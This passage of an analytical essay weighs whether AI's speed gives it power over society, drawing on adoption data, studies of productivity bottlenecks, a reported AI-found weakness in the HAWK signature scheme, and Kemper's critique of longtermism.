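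*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI does good or harm only once somebody deploys it, which gives people many chances to influence the result. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the costs are well known. The guide also finds that AI often speeds up steps that were not bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made them quick.

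If AI changes society only as fast as people adopt it, Harari's fear looks exaggerated, because people set the pace. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a new AI ability can reach hundreds of millions of users at once, whereas people came to the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections got faster. Users then have to keep deciding whether to adopt it, while others tell them they will fall behind if they don't. A law firm, for example, is not really free to wait if all its rivals use AI.

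Figures from the past two years mostly show slow adoption of AI. Almost a year after ChatGPT users got access to reasoning models, fewer than 1% used them on a given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reported in early 2026 that 80% of firms in a large survey saw no effect on their productivity or employment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow". In November 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, by the historian of technology Lee Vinsel, still described people as adopting AI in the most normal way imaginable.

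However, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in yearly revenue by July 2026, and customers would be unlikely to pay that much for something they barely used. AI's own limits may also cause part of the delay, since OpenAI's agents were dependable only on real tasks of about 15 minutes. That part could disappear as the agents improve, even if institutions don't change.

A more serious gap in the argument from slow adoption is that it applies only where the fast party needs somebody else's consent. A drug company needs approval from regulators, and a software company needs customers. But hackers do not need consent, and an AI company can use its own models for research without persuading anyone. METR's best guess is that this use of models accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves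 itself, which looks less convincing since METR's report. Their more basic point still holds, because even an AI that had improved itself would have to act on the world through somebody's computers, factories or institutions.

### Tasks that are wholly digital

Recent studies of programmers and scientists fit Amdahl's law. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) described research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by 30%, coding must have made up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This estimate is crude, since more coding activity is not quite the same as faster coding, and 180% is the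 top of the range. But people still have to choose what to build and check that it works before releasing it, and downloads depend on whether anyone wants the program.

Codreanu and colleagues found something similar in science. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, they surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. A longer list of hypotheses is useful if it lets scientists choose better ideas to test, but it does not by itself mean more discoveries.

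The result is very different in cryptography, where the entire task can take place on a computer. In July 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher, the model took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving a strength of 128 bits reduces an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, or by a factor of 18 billion billion.

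Two years is almost 300 times as long as 60 hours, but the experts also had other things to do, so the model was not necessarily 300 times as fast. If, like other leading models, it wrote 25 times as fast as people speak, it could have produced in 60 hours what a person would take about 1,500 hours to say. That is roughly nine months of full-time work for one person, and the reviewers may well have spent more than that between them. The model probably succeeded mostly because it was good at cryptography, and its speed may then have let it finish in days rather than months.

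Speed can decide a purely digital contest between opponents of equal ability. If each doubling of search in chess is worth up to 80 rating points, a program that ran 26 times as fast as an identical opponent would lead by up to 375 points and score as much as 90%.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Withdrawing it was easy because nobody had deployed it. If banks and governments had built HAWK into millions of devices, replacing it would have taken years, while attackers could have copied the method in seconds. That speed would have given attackers real power over defenders, because the attack would have been wholly digital and needed nobody's consent, while the repair would have depended on committees, manufacturers and users who delay updates.

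The fifth premise is therefore most convincing where people depend on digital systems that they cannot quickly repair or switch off, and much less convincing where the fast party needs laboratories, permits or customers. The boundary between these cases can move, because a hospital or power station that connects its controls to a network makes more of its work digital. Defenders can use fast machines too. The weakness in HAWK came to light before anyone relied on the scheme.

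### Kemper's critique

Kemper distrusts talk of vast and tiny time scales because of the interests it serves. He contrasts deep time with "microtime", in which digital systems operate too fast for people to perceive. He mainly criticises longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Technology billionaires have given longtermist organisations a great deal of money, and he argues that these donors benefit when people think about trillions of future lives instead of the harm the donors' companies do now.

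His central example is the Clock of the Long Now, a project of Brand's foundation meant to encourage people to think in generations and millennia. Jeff Bezos gave the project $42 million and is hosting the full-scale clock on his land in Texas, although his company, Amazon, made its fortune from one-click shopping and same-day delivery. Kemper also points to a physical connection between the two time scales, since the fastest machines need metals that took billions of years to accumulate in the Earth's crust. Mining those metals damages the planet on which any long future depends.

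He does not discuss comparisons between AI and evolution, but his criticism applies to them. Describing a company's product as the next stage in the history of life makes the product sound more valuable and the company's decisions sound less like decisions. Harari's remark that AI moves at an inorganic speed has this fault. Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the recent growth in training compute, so the speed depends heavily on how much a few executives and investors choose to spend.

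The best reply is that a claim can serve somebody's interests and still be true. Anthropic had an obvious reason to publicise its model's success against HAWK, but HAWK's designers, who had strong reasons to defend their scheme, withdrew it within a day. Longtermism is also an odd choice for an industry that only wants moral cover. As Kemper notes, the longtermist philosopher Toby Ord worries much more about runaway AI than about climate change, which makes the industry's most valuable product look like a threat to humanity. A sceptic could answer that such warnings advertise the product's power, but they have also given governments reasons to regulate it.

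Kemper accepts much of the fifth premise. He writes that very fast systems "acquire disproportional agency" because they act before people can, and cites trading algorithms and software that chooses what users see next. He differs from Harari mainly over who benefits. In both of Kemper's examples, the machines' owners collect the profits. The owners hold the power that comes with speed as long as they can still control their machines.
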